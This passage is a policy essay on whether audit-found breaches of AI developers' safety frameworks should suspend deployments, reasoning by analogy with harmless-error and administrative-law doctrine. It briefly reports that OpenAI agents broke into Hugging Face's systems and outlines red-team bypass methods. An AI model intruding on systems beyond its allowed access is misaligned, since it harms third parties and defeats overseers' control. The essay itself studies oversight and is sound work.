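# When Procedural Breaches Found in an Audit Should Suspend an AI Deployment

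## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that build the most capable AI systems write their own safety rules, and California law now holds the largest of them to those rules. The rules set out which tests a model must undergo, who must approve its release and what the company must monitor once people use it. A procedural breach occurs when the company skips one of these required steps, or does it late or badly. The question is what should happen to a system already in use when an audit finds a breach but nobody knows of any harm that followed. The company might have to stop the system, fix the fault while the system keeps running, or face no consequence unless the breach affected the outcome.

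Criminal courts, financial auditors and aviation inspectors have long dealt with versions of this problem, and it became a practical one for AI in 2026. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pact on internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the pact as a continuation of self-regulation. In November, OpenAI gave access to four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). There is little earlier practice to learn from. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside checks on whether developers follow their own rules were still limited, partly because no standardised external audits existed.

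### Deployment and suspension

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. The paper defines deployment as making such a system available to customers or the company's own staff for direct, economically relevant use. Under this definition, a company deploys a model even if only its own engineers use it to write code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off test environments, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment to everyone else. A model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next.

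A suspension is a temporary stop, full or partial, to the use or release of a system. In a partial suspension, the company might withdraw a model from the public while staff keep using it, switch off one function such as web access, or close the system to one group of users. The main alternative is remedy in operation, where the company corrects the breach while the system stays in use. A cure period combines the two by giving the company a fixed time to correct the breach and imposing a heavier consequence if it fails.

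### What a safety framework requires

A developer's safety framework is its published set of rules for testing its models and deciding whether to train, use or release them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards on deployment, and eleven describe protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy.

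The company therefore has to test the model before releasing it. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari explains that evaluators give the model harmful requests to see whether it refuses, while a "red team" tries to bypass its safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. Seven of METR's twelve companies also commit to drawing out the model's full abilities, so that it does not appear safe only because the test was weak. If the model crosses a threshold, the company needs the matching safeguards before release.

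Developers still have duties after they release a model. OpenAI writes that it monitors frontier models across most internal and external deployments, and nine of the twelve frameworks specify when or how often the company must test, which can include testing again after release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires documents both before and after release. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a frontier model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists the later requirements as yearly updates of the framework, quarterly summaries to regulators and reports of incidents. SB 53 also obliges a large developer to "comply with" the framework it wrote, so a company that departs from its own rules may also be breaking the law. However, the advocacy group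 ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves detection to journalists, whistleblowers and a suspicious attorney general.

Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting a deployment. As METR defines them, these conditions apply when a dangerous capability emerges before the company has adequate safeguards. They do not cover a skipped test or a missing signature unless the missing step turns out to have hidden such a capability. The counts may become outdated, as OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

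### How a compliance audit checks it

A compliance audit is an independent check of whether a developer followed its framework or the law. Much of the early work is turning promises that are too vague to check into concrete controls. For example, a promise that safety documents will "remain accurate" after release could become a threat review each quarter or two named employees who look after the documents. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes one method for the next step, in which the auditor tests a random sample of the controls and records any deviations.

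The auditor works from evidence of very different strength:

- Documents, such as board minutes, process descriptions and approval emails, show what the company intended and part of what it did. They are cheap to hand over, but a tidy set of minutes does not prove that the meeting discussed anything.
- Interviews reach the habits that nobody wrote down. They depend on staff who are willing to talk, and an employee who fears for a job or a bonus may hold back.
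- System logs record what happened and when. They may contain personal data and trade secrets, so companies guard them.
- Tests let the auditor check a result directly, by running an evaluation on the model again or by rehearsing the response to an incident. They need expertise, computing power and access to the right version.

OpenAI's November arrangements show roughly how much access outsiders now get. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors may receive saved copies of models from different points in training, source code, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none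 can read the company's internal messages. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research on a further condition, that it may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards for such work exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. These assessments cover particular safety claims and are narrower than a full compliance audit, but an auditor on similar terms would struggle to learn of a breach that left no written record.

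Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies. The highest level, which they think is not yet feasible, would let the auditor rule out material deception. They also point out that developers change models and the surrounding software all the time, so a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds. This matters for suspension because a clean finding may no longer describe the running system, and a breach may concern a version that nobody uses any more.

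### Compliance, adequacy and harm

An adequacy review assesses whether the rules themselves are good enough to control the risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) carried out one in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, comparing twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, triple the median of about 18%. A developer could keep every commitment in such a low-scoring framework and pass a compliance audit with no breaches found.

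Vague rules make both kinds of check harder. Stelling and colleagues found commitments so loose that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. In its November account of its process, OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group. A release without that review would breach a framework that used the words "must be reviewed", but not one that used "may be reviewed".

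A bad outcome is distinct from both. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has since written that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, which means sealing a model off in a restricted environment. That lesson is about adequacy, and it would hold even if every employee had followed every rule. A company can also skip a test on a model that turns out to be harmless. A breach is at most evidence of danger, and the strength of that evidence depends on which step the company missed.

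### Four possible rules

Homewood and colleagues offer companies a related choice, ranging from no delay after a bad finding to a delay until the company complies in every area. For a system already in use, four rules cover most of the options.

- *Every breach suspends.* Nobody has to judge how serious a breach is, so a company with money at stake cannot argue its way out of a stop. Staff also know beforehand that any skipped step will take the product off the market, which gives them a reason to skip none.
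- *Breaches in areas named beforehand suspend.* The developer or a regulator picks out the steps that matter most at a time when nobody knows who will breach them or what a stop would cost. Users and staff can read the list in advance, and a late form cannot take a system away from people who depend on it.
- *Material breaches suspend.* A breach is material if it is important enough to matter to the decision at hand, so whoever decides can look at the circumstances and can catch a serious lapse that no list foresaw. The rule spares the system over trifles without waiting for proof of damage.
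- *Only breaches shown to have changed an outcome suspend.* Users lose the system only where compliance would have led to a different result, so nobody pays for a stop over a lapse that made no difference. The rule also ties the sanction to the reason for having safety steps at all.

The last of these is a strict form of what lawyers would recognise as an outcome test, and its effect depends on how "outcome" and "shown" are read. "Outcome" can mean harm in the world or the company's decision to release, which a properly run test might have reversed. "Shown" puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the suspension; a softer version would suspend if the breach *may* have changed the result. Under any of the four, a breach that does not lead to suspension can still bring a fine, a cure period or a duty to publish the finding.

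### An invented example

In this invented case, a developer released a general-purpose model in March to the public and to its own staff. The developer's framework requires a risk report to the state regulator every quarter, a test for dangerous capabilities on the version it intends to release, a review by its safety committee before anyone approves the release, and complete logs from the systems that monitor use. In September an outside auditor finds four breaches. The model is still running, and nobody knows of any harm.

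Breach A is a risk report that the developer filed three days late. The auditor knows the due date and the filing date, and can see that the report is complete. The auditor cannot tell from the file why it was late. Somebody may have forgotten to file it, or may have held it back until an awkward result looked better. It is also unclear whether the regulator would have done anything with the report in those three days.

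In Breach B, the developer ran the dangerous-capability test on an earlier version of the model, then trained the model further before releasing it. The earlier version scored below the threshold. Nobody knows how the released version would have scored, because further training can add abilities. The developer still has the released version and could run the test on it now.

In breach C, an executive approved the release without the safety committee's review. The approval email exists, and the committee's minutes don't mention the model. It is unknown whether the committee would have agreed, refused or asked for further safeguards, or why the executive bypassed it. The developer can convene the committee today, but its members would be judging a model that has been in use for six months without known harm, a different decision from the one they would have faced in March.

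Breach D is a six-week gap in the monitoring logs from the middle of the summer. The logs before and after the gap show no sign of misuse. The auditor does not know whether the monitors kept working but failed to save their records, whether they stopped, or whether somebody deleted the files. "No known harm" is less reassuring here than for the late report, because evidence of harm would most likely have appeared in the missing logs. User complaints or billing records might show some of what happened. Testing the model today would not show what people did with it during those weeks.

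## Harmless error in criminal courts

An appeal court that finds a mistake in a criminal trial faces a problem much like the auditor's. The judges must decide whether the verdict can stand even though somebody broke a rule. If they find that the mistake did not affect the result, they call it a harmless error and leave the conviction alone. If they reverse the conviction instead, the prosecution can usually try the defendant again.

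### Why courts stopped reversing for every error

*Harmless Errors Are Harming Our Courts' Integrity* (Wetmore, 2026) traces the harmless error rule to England, where nineteenth-century appeal courts reversed judgments for almost any departure from procedure. Parliament told them to stop in 1873 and again in 1907, but judges largely disregarded both statutes. English law did not allow a second trial after a reversal, so a trivial error could free a guilty person for good.

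American courts were just as strict, although they did allow retrials. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), Justice Wiley Rutledge recalled that the criminal trial had become "a game for sowing reversible error in the record". A lawyer who expected to lose could hope for a mistake, appeal because of it and try the case again before a new jury. Congress responded in 1919 by requiring federal courts to disregard technical errors unless they affected the parties' "substantial rights". By 1967 all fifty states had harmless-error rules of their own. Suspending an AI system for every breach would bring back the same weakness, because anyone who wanted the system off the market would only have to find one minor breach, such as a late form.

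### What the judges ask, and who has to prove it

In Kotteakos, federal prosecutors charged 32 people with a single conspiracy to obtain government-insured housing loans by fraud. The evidence showed at least eight separate schemes, linked only by the broker who handled the applications. The trial judge nevertheless told the jurors that there was one conspiracy and they could hold the acts of any member against all the others. The jury convicted seven defendants. A lower appeal court recognised the mistake but upheld the convictions of Kotteakos and two others because their guilt was "so manifest".

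The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Rutledge wrote that appeal judges should ask how the error affected the jurors' decision, not whether the jurors reached the right answer. The judges must overturn the conviction if the error had a substantial influence, or if they remain in "grave doubt" about whether it did. The burden of proof depends on the kind of error. If the error is technical, the defendant must show that it affected a substantial right. If the error would naturally damage such a right, the side that wants to keep the verdict must defend it.

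For two decades afterwards, an error that violated the Constitution still led to a new trial every time. The U.S. Supreme Court changed this in *Chapman v. California* (1967). A California jury had convicted Ruth Elizabeth Chapman and Thomas LeRoy Teale of robbing, kidnapping and murdering a bartender. Neither testified. The prosecutor repeatedly told the jury that their silence counted against them, and the judge said that jurors could draw that inference. State law allowed this at the time, but the Supreme Court soon ruled in another case that the practice violated the right not to testify against oneself.

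The defendants argued that any constitutional error should void a conviction automatically. The Court disagreed because some of these errors are too small to matter, but it held that a conviction can stand only if the prosecution proves beyond reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict. Justice Hugo Black placed the burden on the prosecution because it had benefited from the error.

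Teale's appeal shows that the outcome can depend on which question a court asks. The California Supreme Court found the proof of his guilt "overwhelming" and upheld the conviction. In effect, it asked whether the result would have been the same without the prosecutor's remarks. The U.S. Supreme Court asked whether the remarks had contributed to the result. The jurors had heard them throughout the closing argument, and the Court could not rule out that they had an effect, so it reversed. Both answers can be correct, because a second jury that never heard the remarks might also have convicted Teale, even if the first jury relied on them. The different questions don't fully explain the different results, however, because Black also thought the evidence was weaker than the California judges did. He believed that fair-minded jurors might well have acquitted without the remarks.

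The two questions overlapped again in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Neder v. United States* (1999). Ellis Neder, a lawyer and property developer, left more than $5 million off his tax returns. To convict him, the jury had to find that the false figures were material, meaning capable of influencing the tax authority's decision. The trial judge decided this himself instead of leaving it to the jury. Neder had not disputed materiality at trial; he argued that borrowed money did not count as income.

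The Court held that the error was harmless. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that judges may excuse a missing finding if the defendant did not contest the point and the evidence for it is so strong that the verdict "would have been the same absent the error". The prosecution's burden remained proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Court would have expected a different answer if Neder had contested the point with evidence that could support the opposite finding. Rehnquist presented this as an application of Chapman, but because the jury never made the finding, the judges could not examine how the error had influenced it and had to ask what a properly instructed jury would have found. According to FindLaw's summary, four of the other eight justices joined this part of his opinion.

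On a first appeal, the prosecution must prove that an error was harmless, but in later proceedings the defendant must prove that it was harmful, as Edwards explains. In Brecht v. Abrahamson (1993), the Supreme Court told federal courts reviewing state convictions at this later stage to use the Kotteakos test, which is easier for the state to meet, citing the finality of judgments and the difficulty of retrying a case years later.

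### Errors that void the verdict without proof of harm

Chapman exempted some rights from the test. A footnote gave three examples (protection from coerced confessions, the right to a lawyer and the right to an impartial judge) but did not explain what they had in common. The Supreme Court offered an explanation in Arizona v. Fulminante (1991), when it divided constitutional errors into two groups. A trial error happens while the two sides present their case to the jury, so judges can weigh it against the rest of the evidence. A structural error affects the framework of the whole trial, and courts void the verdict without asking whether the error influenced it.

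Under this division, a coerced confession became an ordinary trial error, although Chapman had listed it among the errors that can never be harmless. The Court still found the confession in Fulminante's case harmful. But a regulator who lists breaches that always suspend a deployment should expect pressure to shorten the list, and should record the reason for each entry.

In United States v. Gonzalez-Lopez (2006), the Court held that denying a defendant the lawyer of his choice is a structural error. Another lawyer might have picked different jurors, called different witnesses or negotiated a plea. Judges would have to work out the effect of the denial by speculating about what might have happened "in an alternate universe".

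Weaver v. Massachusetts (2017) gave three reasons for treating an error as structural, and more than one can apply to the same error:

- The right protects something other than the accuracy of the result. A defendant who insists on conducting his own defence will probably do it worse than a lawyer would. The right protects his freedom to choose, so the effect on the verdict is beside the point.
- Nobody can measure the effect, as with the lawyer of choice. The prosecution could almost never prove such an error harmless beyond reasonable doubt, and the Court saw no reason to bear the cost of letting it try.
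- The error always makes the trial unfair, for example when a defendant who cannot pay for a lawyer has to face the charges without one.

Two other decisions bear on safety reviews inside a company. In Sullivan v. Louisiana (1993), the judge misdescribed the standard of reasonable doubt, so the jury never validly found the defendant guilty. The Supreme Court reasoned that a court cannot ask whether an error influenced a verdict if no proper verdict exists. In Williams v. Pennsylvania (2016), one of several judges deciding a case should have stepped aside but did not. The Court refused to treat his participation as harmless, even though his vote was not decisive, because he might have persuaded his colleagues.

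Structural errors are rare, and they do not always void a verdict. A defendant who did not object in time must also show that the error was obvious and seriously damaged the fairness or reputation of the proceedings.

### Objections to the outcome test

Justice Roger Traynor raised an early objection in *The Riddle of Harmless Error* (1970), warning that appeal judges who weigh the evidence for themselves can become a second jury. He proposed a single test based on the federal statute, under which a conviction stands if it is "highly probable" that the error did not affect the jury. He also objected to the legal basis of *Chapman*. Greabe (2016) explains in *The Riddle of Harmless Error Revisited* that the Court never said how the *Chapman* test related to the statute, and that scholars still disagree about whether the Constitution requires that test.

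In Neder, Rehnquist answered the worry that appellate judges would act as a second jury. He argued that they ask only whether the record contains evidence that could rationally lead to the opposite finding on the omitted element. This is a narrower question than guilt or innocence. But the judges must still answer it by weighing evidence that no jury considered for that purpose, so his reply weakens Traynor's objection without removing it.

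Later critics argue that courts no longer apply the test they announce. Wetmore, citing Daniel Epps's *Harmless Errors and Substantial Rights* (2018), says courts have drifted from asking how the error affected the verdict to asking whether the defendant is guilty. WVXU's *Improper Conduct* reports an example. A detective told jurors that a video showed the flash of a gun, which implied that the blurry figure approaching the victim's car was the defendant, Baber. The video showed no flash. The appeal judges found the testimony false and inadmissible but let the conviction stand.

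Wetmore's main evidence comes from convicted people whom DNA tests later cleared. Brandon Garrett studied 200 of them. Where their appeals had produced written decisions, courts had ruled an error harmless in 32% of the cases. In 16%, the court accepted that the complaint was valid but still refused relief. An Idaho jury convicted Christopher Tapp, one of Wetmore's examples, of a murder and rape to which another man confessed in 2019. The appeal court had agreed that police took several of Tapp's statements in violation of his right to a lawyer, but it called the error harmless because he had made other admissions.

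These figures do not show how often harmless-error rulings are wrong, because Garrett looked only at people who turned out to be innocent. Nor does innocence prove that a particular error caused the conviction, since a jury that received a faulty instruction can convict an innocent person for some other reason. Wetmore's more useful point is that an error may have helped produce the "other" evidence that judges use to excuse it. A coerced confession can shape later interviews, for example, and a mistaken identification can influence other witnesses.

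In *A Contextual Approach to Harmless Error Review* (2017), Justin Murray objected instead that a test confined to the result ignores most of the interests procedural rules protect, such as a defendant's freedom to make his own choices and protection from discrimination. Murray would have judges ask which interests the broken rule serves and how badly the error damaged them.

Defenders of the outcome test point to the drawbacks of the alternative. In Neder, a retrial would have repeated the contested issues, on which the first jury had been correctly instructed, and nobody planned to argue about the point missing from the instructions. Wetmore also concedes that courts may become less willing to recognise errors if excusing them gets harder. Edwards argues that researchers can scientifically test claims about an error's effect. If that works, fewer errors would count as impossible to measure.

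*Harmless AI Error* (Aidid 2026) extends the debate to AI tools in criminal proceedings. The harmless error rule, which Landes and Posner called probably the most cited rule in modern criminal appeals, depends on judges understanding a mistake well enough to estimate its effect. Aidid argues that AI tools make mistakes that are different in kind from human ones. For instance, a language model converts words to numbers and back, and the resulting errors can be hard to predict or even notice. He proposes an "AI error threshold", based on arbitrariness, to separate errors that suit the ordinary test from those that need scrutiny closer to that for structural error. Although the proposal concerns evidence and decisions in court, and a developer's skipped safety step is a human lapse, it gives a reason to be careful with any claim that a breach was harmless because the model "should" have behaved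 as expected.

### The tests applied to the four breaches

In the invented case, breaches B and C came before the release, so the outcome to examine is the decision to release the model in March. The late report and the missing logs came afterwards, so they can only have affected decisions about whether to keep it running, or on what terms.

Breach A, the report filed three days late, is the sort of technical error Congress had in mind in 1919. Under Kotteakos, whoever wanted a suspension would have to show that the delay mattered. If the regulator read the complete report and took no action, it is unlikely to have acted three days earlier. The auditor would have to treat a deliberate delay as a more serious breach.

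In Breach B, the developer tested an earlier version of the model. If the developer now tests the released version and it scores below the threshold, the two questions have different answers, as they did for Teale. The breach was harmless on the first question, because the release would probably have gone ahead anyway, but not on the second, because the people who approved the release relied on the earlier version's score. The first question seems the better guide to safety here, since the test exists to find dangerous abilities and a proper test has found none. Until someone tests the released version, though, the developer cannot use the earlier version's score to meet the Chapman burden.

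Breach C, the release without the safety committee's review, comes closest to structural error. As in Sullivan, the effect of the breach can't be assessed, because the committee made no decision to examine. The review also protects more than the accuracy of a single decision, because it prevents an executive with an interest in the launch from deciding alone. The third reason in Weaver fits badly, because a company can release a safe model without asking its committee.

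An opponent of suspension would cite Neder and argue that the committee would have had no reason to refuse if every test result was far below the threshold and nobody at the company had raised a concern. This argument is fair for a committee that only checks scores, but weaker if the members were supposed to question the tests themselves, since their questions might have produced the missing evidence. Even if the breach is treated as a structural error, the ordinary remedy for such an error is a new trial. The equivalent would be a suspension until the committee has reviewed the model, after which the developer could release it again.

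The outcome for Breach D, the six-week gap in the monitoring logs, depends almost entirely on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer has to show that the gap was harmless, it will probably fail unless other records cover the missing weeks. If the regulator has to show harm instead, the developer wins because of the gap it created. Arizona v. Youngblood is a discouraging precedent from American criminal law. Police had stored biological evidence so badly that it degraded, and the Supreme Court denied Larry Youngblood relief because he could not show that they had acted in bad faith. By 2000 laboratories could test the degraded material, and Wetmore reports that the results cleared him and matched another man.

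### A finished trial and a running system

An appeal court reviews a trial that has ended, so an error that did not influence the jury then cannot influence it later. A deployment continues, with new users and new requests every day, and staff may connect the model to tools it did not have in March. If the released version in Breach B has a dangerous ability that nobody has yet used, six months without harm are poor evidence that the seventh will be safe. The auditor could use the court's question to learn whether the breach has already done damage, but the decision to suspend depends much more on the damage it could still do.

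Criminal trials and AI suspensions also put different people at risk. The strict burden of proof in Chapman protects defendants who may lose their liberty or their lives, and Rutledge accepted in Kotteakos that judges need not treat errors in civil cases the same way. When a deployment is suspended, the developer loses revenue and its users lose a service, but if the system keeps running, outsiders may bear much of the risk. There is no obvious reason to require proof beyond reasonable doubt in that setting. Black's argument about who should bear the burden of proof applies more easily to AI, because the developer gained from the skipped step and holds most of the evidence about its effect.

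An auditor may be able to run a new test, whereas appeal judges mostly have to work from the record of the original trial. In Brecht, the difficulty of retrying an old case counted in favour of leaving the conviction alone. In Breach B, a proper test is still possible, so the doubt may last only as long as the test takes. The developer and the regulator have to decide whether the model should keep running in the meantime.

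## Procedural defects in government decisions and data protection

A railway permit, a licence fee or a police surveillance system usually stays in place while lawyers argue about the procedure behind it. A judge who finds a defect must decide whether to stop the activity or let it continue while the agency corrects the mistake. An AI regulator's position is more like this judge's than a criminal appeal court's.

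### Who has to show that the error mattered

American courts that review federal agencies must take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", another name for the harmless error rule. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009) settled who normally has to prove that an error caused harm. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays benefits to people disabled by military service. By law, it must tell each claimant what evidence is missing, which of it the VA will look for and which the claimant must supply. In this case, the VA had sent incomplete letters to two veterans.

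Woodrow Sanders said that a bazooka explosion in 1944 had blinded his right eye. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) sent him a letter listing the evidence he needed, but didn't tell him who had to find it. Patricia Simmons had lost hearing while working near aircraft. The VA accepted that her service had damaged her left ear, but considered the loss too mild for compensation. Its letter to her explained how to link an injury to military service, which the VA no longer disputed, but not how to show that her hearing had got worse.

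A lower appeal court had presumed that every mistake of this kind was harmful unless the VA showed, for example, that the veteran already knew the missing information or had no legal right to the benefit. The Supreme Court rejected this approach by six votes to three. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that judges should look at the facts of each case, and that whoever challenges a decision normally has to explain how the error hurt them. Challengers usually know this at least as well as the agency does, while the VA could hardly prove that no helpful evidence existed anywhere. Breyer accepted that the government bears the burden in criminal cases such as Chapman, because it is trying to take away someone's liberty.

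Sanders lost because, in six decades of pursuing his claim, he never said what evidence a better letter would have led him to find. The Court thought Simmons's case was harder, because she had missed an examination of her hearing that might have revealed further damage, and the VA had never told her about it. The Court sent her case back for the veterans' court to reconsider.

Breyer also accepted that a court that sees many similar cases may learn that certain mistakes usually do harm, and that this knowledge may "influence, though not control" its later decisions. AI auditors could eventually do the same. If repeated audits found that further training often pushed models over a threshold, a regulator would have good reason to treat a test on the wrong version as serious from the start. Too few audits exist to support such a generalisation now.

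In dissent, Justice David Souter pointed out that American courts sometimes make agencies prove that an error was harmless. One appeal court had found that the challenger should not bear the burden when an agency had completely skipped the public consultation required for a new rule. Souter thought placing the burden on the VA would give it a strong incentive to send proper letters. He also cited cases in which the VA had met that burden, which weakens Breyer's claim that the burden was unreasonable.

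### Leaving a flawed decision in force

Even when an error matters, American judges don't have to cancel the decision immediately. They can send it back to the agency and leave it in force while the agency corrects the error, which lawyers call remand without vacatur. The usual test comes from Allied-Signal v. NRC (1993), a federal appeals court case about fees. Congress had told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover all its costs from the recipients of its regulatory services and to divide them "fairly and equitably". Two companies challenged how the Commission had done this. The court found part of the Commission's reasoning inadequate but left the fee rule in force while the Commission reconsidered it.

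Judges who apply the test weigh two factors:

- *The seriousness of the defect.* This depends largely on how much doubt the defect raises about whether the agency made the right choice. If an agency explained a sensible decision badly, it may be able to explain it properly and keep it.
- *The disruption from setting the decision aside.* A temporary change does more damage if the agency is likely to reverse it soon afterwards. In Allied-Signal, the Commission would have had to refund fees that it might never have recovered, even if it later justified them.

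The Supreme Court touched on the same issue in a 2025 case about a railway. American agencies must study the significant environmental effects of certain projects before approving them. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), a federal board had authorised a new 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. Environmental groups and a Colorado county objected that the board had not examined the effects closely enough. The Court sided with the board 8–0. It held that judges owe agencies substantial deference in such cases, and that the board did not have to study projects separate from the railway in time and place.

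Lawyers disagree about how far the Court went on flawed reviews. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* reports that a court that sends a flawed review back to the agency does not always have to set aside the project's approval in the meantime. Schwabe's *Pruning the NEPA Judicial Oak* describes a stricter rule, under which courts should not invalidate an approval unless the agency will probably refuse it after a new review. If a proper review had a 30% chance of leading to a refusal, the project would go ahead under Schwabe's version, but a judge could still stop it under Perkins Coie's. Perkins Coie's more cautious reading seems safer, because the Court had already accepted the board's review and had no defect to remedy.

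Either version would be easier to justify for a railway than for an AI model. American environmental law requires agencies to study the damage a project may do, but they may still approve it afterwards. But a missing capability test may conceal a result that would have blocked the release under the developer's own framework.

### British and European outcome tests

Under section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, the High Court of England and Wales must refuse a remedy if it appears "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different without the official's mistake. According to the explanatory notes to the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015*, which added this rule, it also applies when somebody asks for permission to bring a case, so a judge can end the case before a full hearing. The court may disregard the rule for reasons of exceptional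 public interest.

A recent immigration case exposed a difficulty with this test. UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different?* (2026) describes how the Home Secretary refused Ms Hippolyte indefinite leave to remain because she did not meet the criteria, without considering whether to make an exception. The first judge agreed that this was a mistake but refused a remedy because he thought it highly likely that she would have received the same answer anyway. The Court of Appeal overturned his decision in 2025. Jackson's *The "highly likely" test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act* reports that no appeal court had reversed such a refusal before. When an official has never exercised a discretion, a judge who predicts the result comes close to exercising it in the official's place. An auditor who predicted what a safety committee would have decided would similarly come close to making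 the committee's decision for it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gives challengers more protection. In *Gemeinde Altrip v Land Rheinland-Pfalz* (2013), a German municipality, a company and a local man opposed a flood-retention scheme on former Rhine floodplain, arguing that the authorities had assessed its environmental effects inadequately. For such projects, German law allowed challenges to a missing assessment but not to an inadequate one. German courts also generally required challengers to prove that a proper procedure might have led to a different decision.

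The CJEU rejected both restrictions. It accepted that some defects make no difference and that a country may turn away complaints about them. However, the challenger must not bear any of the burden of proof, because environmental assessments are so technical that such a burden could make the right to complain almost useless. The national court must rely on the case file and on evidence from the developer or the authorities. It must also consider how serious the defect was and whether it deprived the public of information or a chance to take part.

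The ruling is less clear about how sure the court has to be. At one point, the CJEU wrote that judges must be able to conclude that the decision would have been the same without the defect. Its formal answer requires only that this be "conceivable", which would be true of almost any decision. Landmark Chambers' *Altrip C-72/12 CJEU upholding discretion in environmental law cases* adds that Altrip concerned standing, meaning who may bring a challenge, and not the remedy a successful challenger should receive. The ruling therefore settles who has to prove the effect of a defect, but not whether construction should stop.

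The opposite answers in Shinseki and Altrip make more sense given what each challenger could know. Sanders knew his own medical history and could say what else he would have looked for. The landowners by the Rhine could not easily tell what a better assessment would have found. A regulator who discovers a skipped capability test has the same difficulty as the landowners, which strengthens the case for putting the burden on the developer. Breyer's concern about proving a negative still applies to Breach D, the gap in the monitoring logs, even if the developer is honest.

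### Police face recognition in South Wales

The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) concerned facial recognition software that the police were already using on the public. Officers mounted cameras on vehicles or posts at large events, and the software compared passing faces with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. It deleted the facial data immediately if it found no match, and if it found a possible match, an officer compared the two pictures before anyone approached the person. The police used the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had filmed him twice in Cardiff, once on a shopping street and once at a defence exhibition.

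A lower court had dismissed all his complaints, but the Court of Appeal upheld three of them. The most basic was that no clear rules limited where the police could use the system or whom they could put on a watchlist. Officers had so much discretion that the intrusion into people's privacy was not "in accordance with the law". The police had also carried out a data protection impact assessment, which is a study of the risks that a system poses to people's rights. According to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police Press Summary* (2020), it was deficient because the police wrote it assuming that they were not infringing the right to privacy. Finally, the police had never properly checked whether the software was biased. This breached their equality duty, which obliges public authorities to consider how a policy may affect people of different races and sexes.

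The lower court had counted it in the police's favour that nobody had shown the software was biased. The appeal judges replied that this "put the cart before the horse". The duty exists so that an authority looks for information it might otherwise overlook, and an authority that never looks will have found no problem. A developer who skips a safety test and then points to the absence of known harm is open to the same criticism.

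The police offered other evidence in place of a proper check. One officer had reviewed 290 alerts. Of the alerts for women, 82% were false, compared with 66% for men, but many of the false alerts for women involved two people on the watchlist with unusually generic features. He concluded that he had seen no bias. The judges objected that he had looked only at people who triggered an alert. To compare the error rates, he would also have needed to know the sex and ethnicity of everyone who had walked past the cameras, but the system had deleted that data.

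A manager at the supplier said the software's training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnic groups, but the company kept the details confidential, so nobody could verify this. The police also obtained his statement only after Bridges sued. The judges accepted that a company may have commercial reasons for secrecy, but held that this did not excuse the police's failure to investigate. Having an officer check every match did not satisfy the duty either, because people also misidentify faces and the duty concerned what the police needed to find out beforehand.

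Despite these findings, the court did not order the police to stop using the system. Both sides agreed that the only remedy needed was a declaration, a formal statement of how the police had broken the law. It covered the two occasions in Cardiff and the "ongoing" use of the system. The judges had also rejected Bridges's argument that the intrusion was disproportionate, because they found that the possible benefits were great and the effect on him was minor. The police did not seek to appeal. They could decide whether to keep using the system, but would have had to correct the defects to do so lawfully. The judges hoped that every force planning to use face recognition would first do everything reasonable to rule out racial and sexual bias.

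### Missing records in a German asylum case

The CJEU reached a different result in *Bundesrepublik Deutschland (Boîte électronique judiciaire)* (C-60/22, 2023). Germany's migration office had rejected an asylum application on the basis of an electronic file about the applicant, then sent the file to a court through an official electronic mailbox. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, required the office to keep a record of how it processed personal data. If the office shared responsibility for the transfer with other bodies, the GDPR also required them to agree who was responsible for what. The German court asked for both documents but received neither a complete record nor an agreement.

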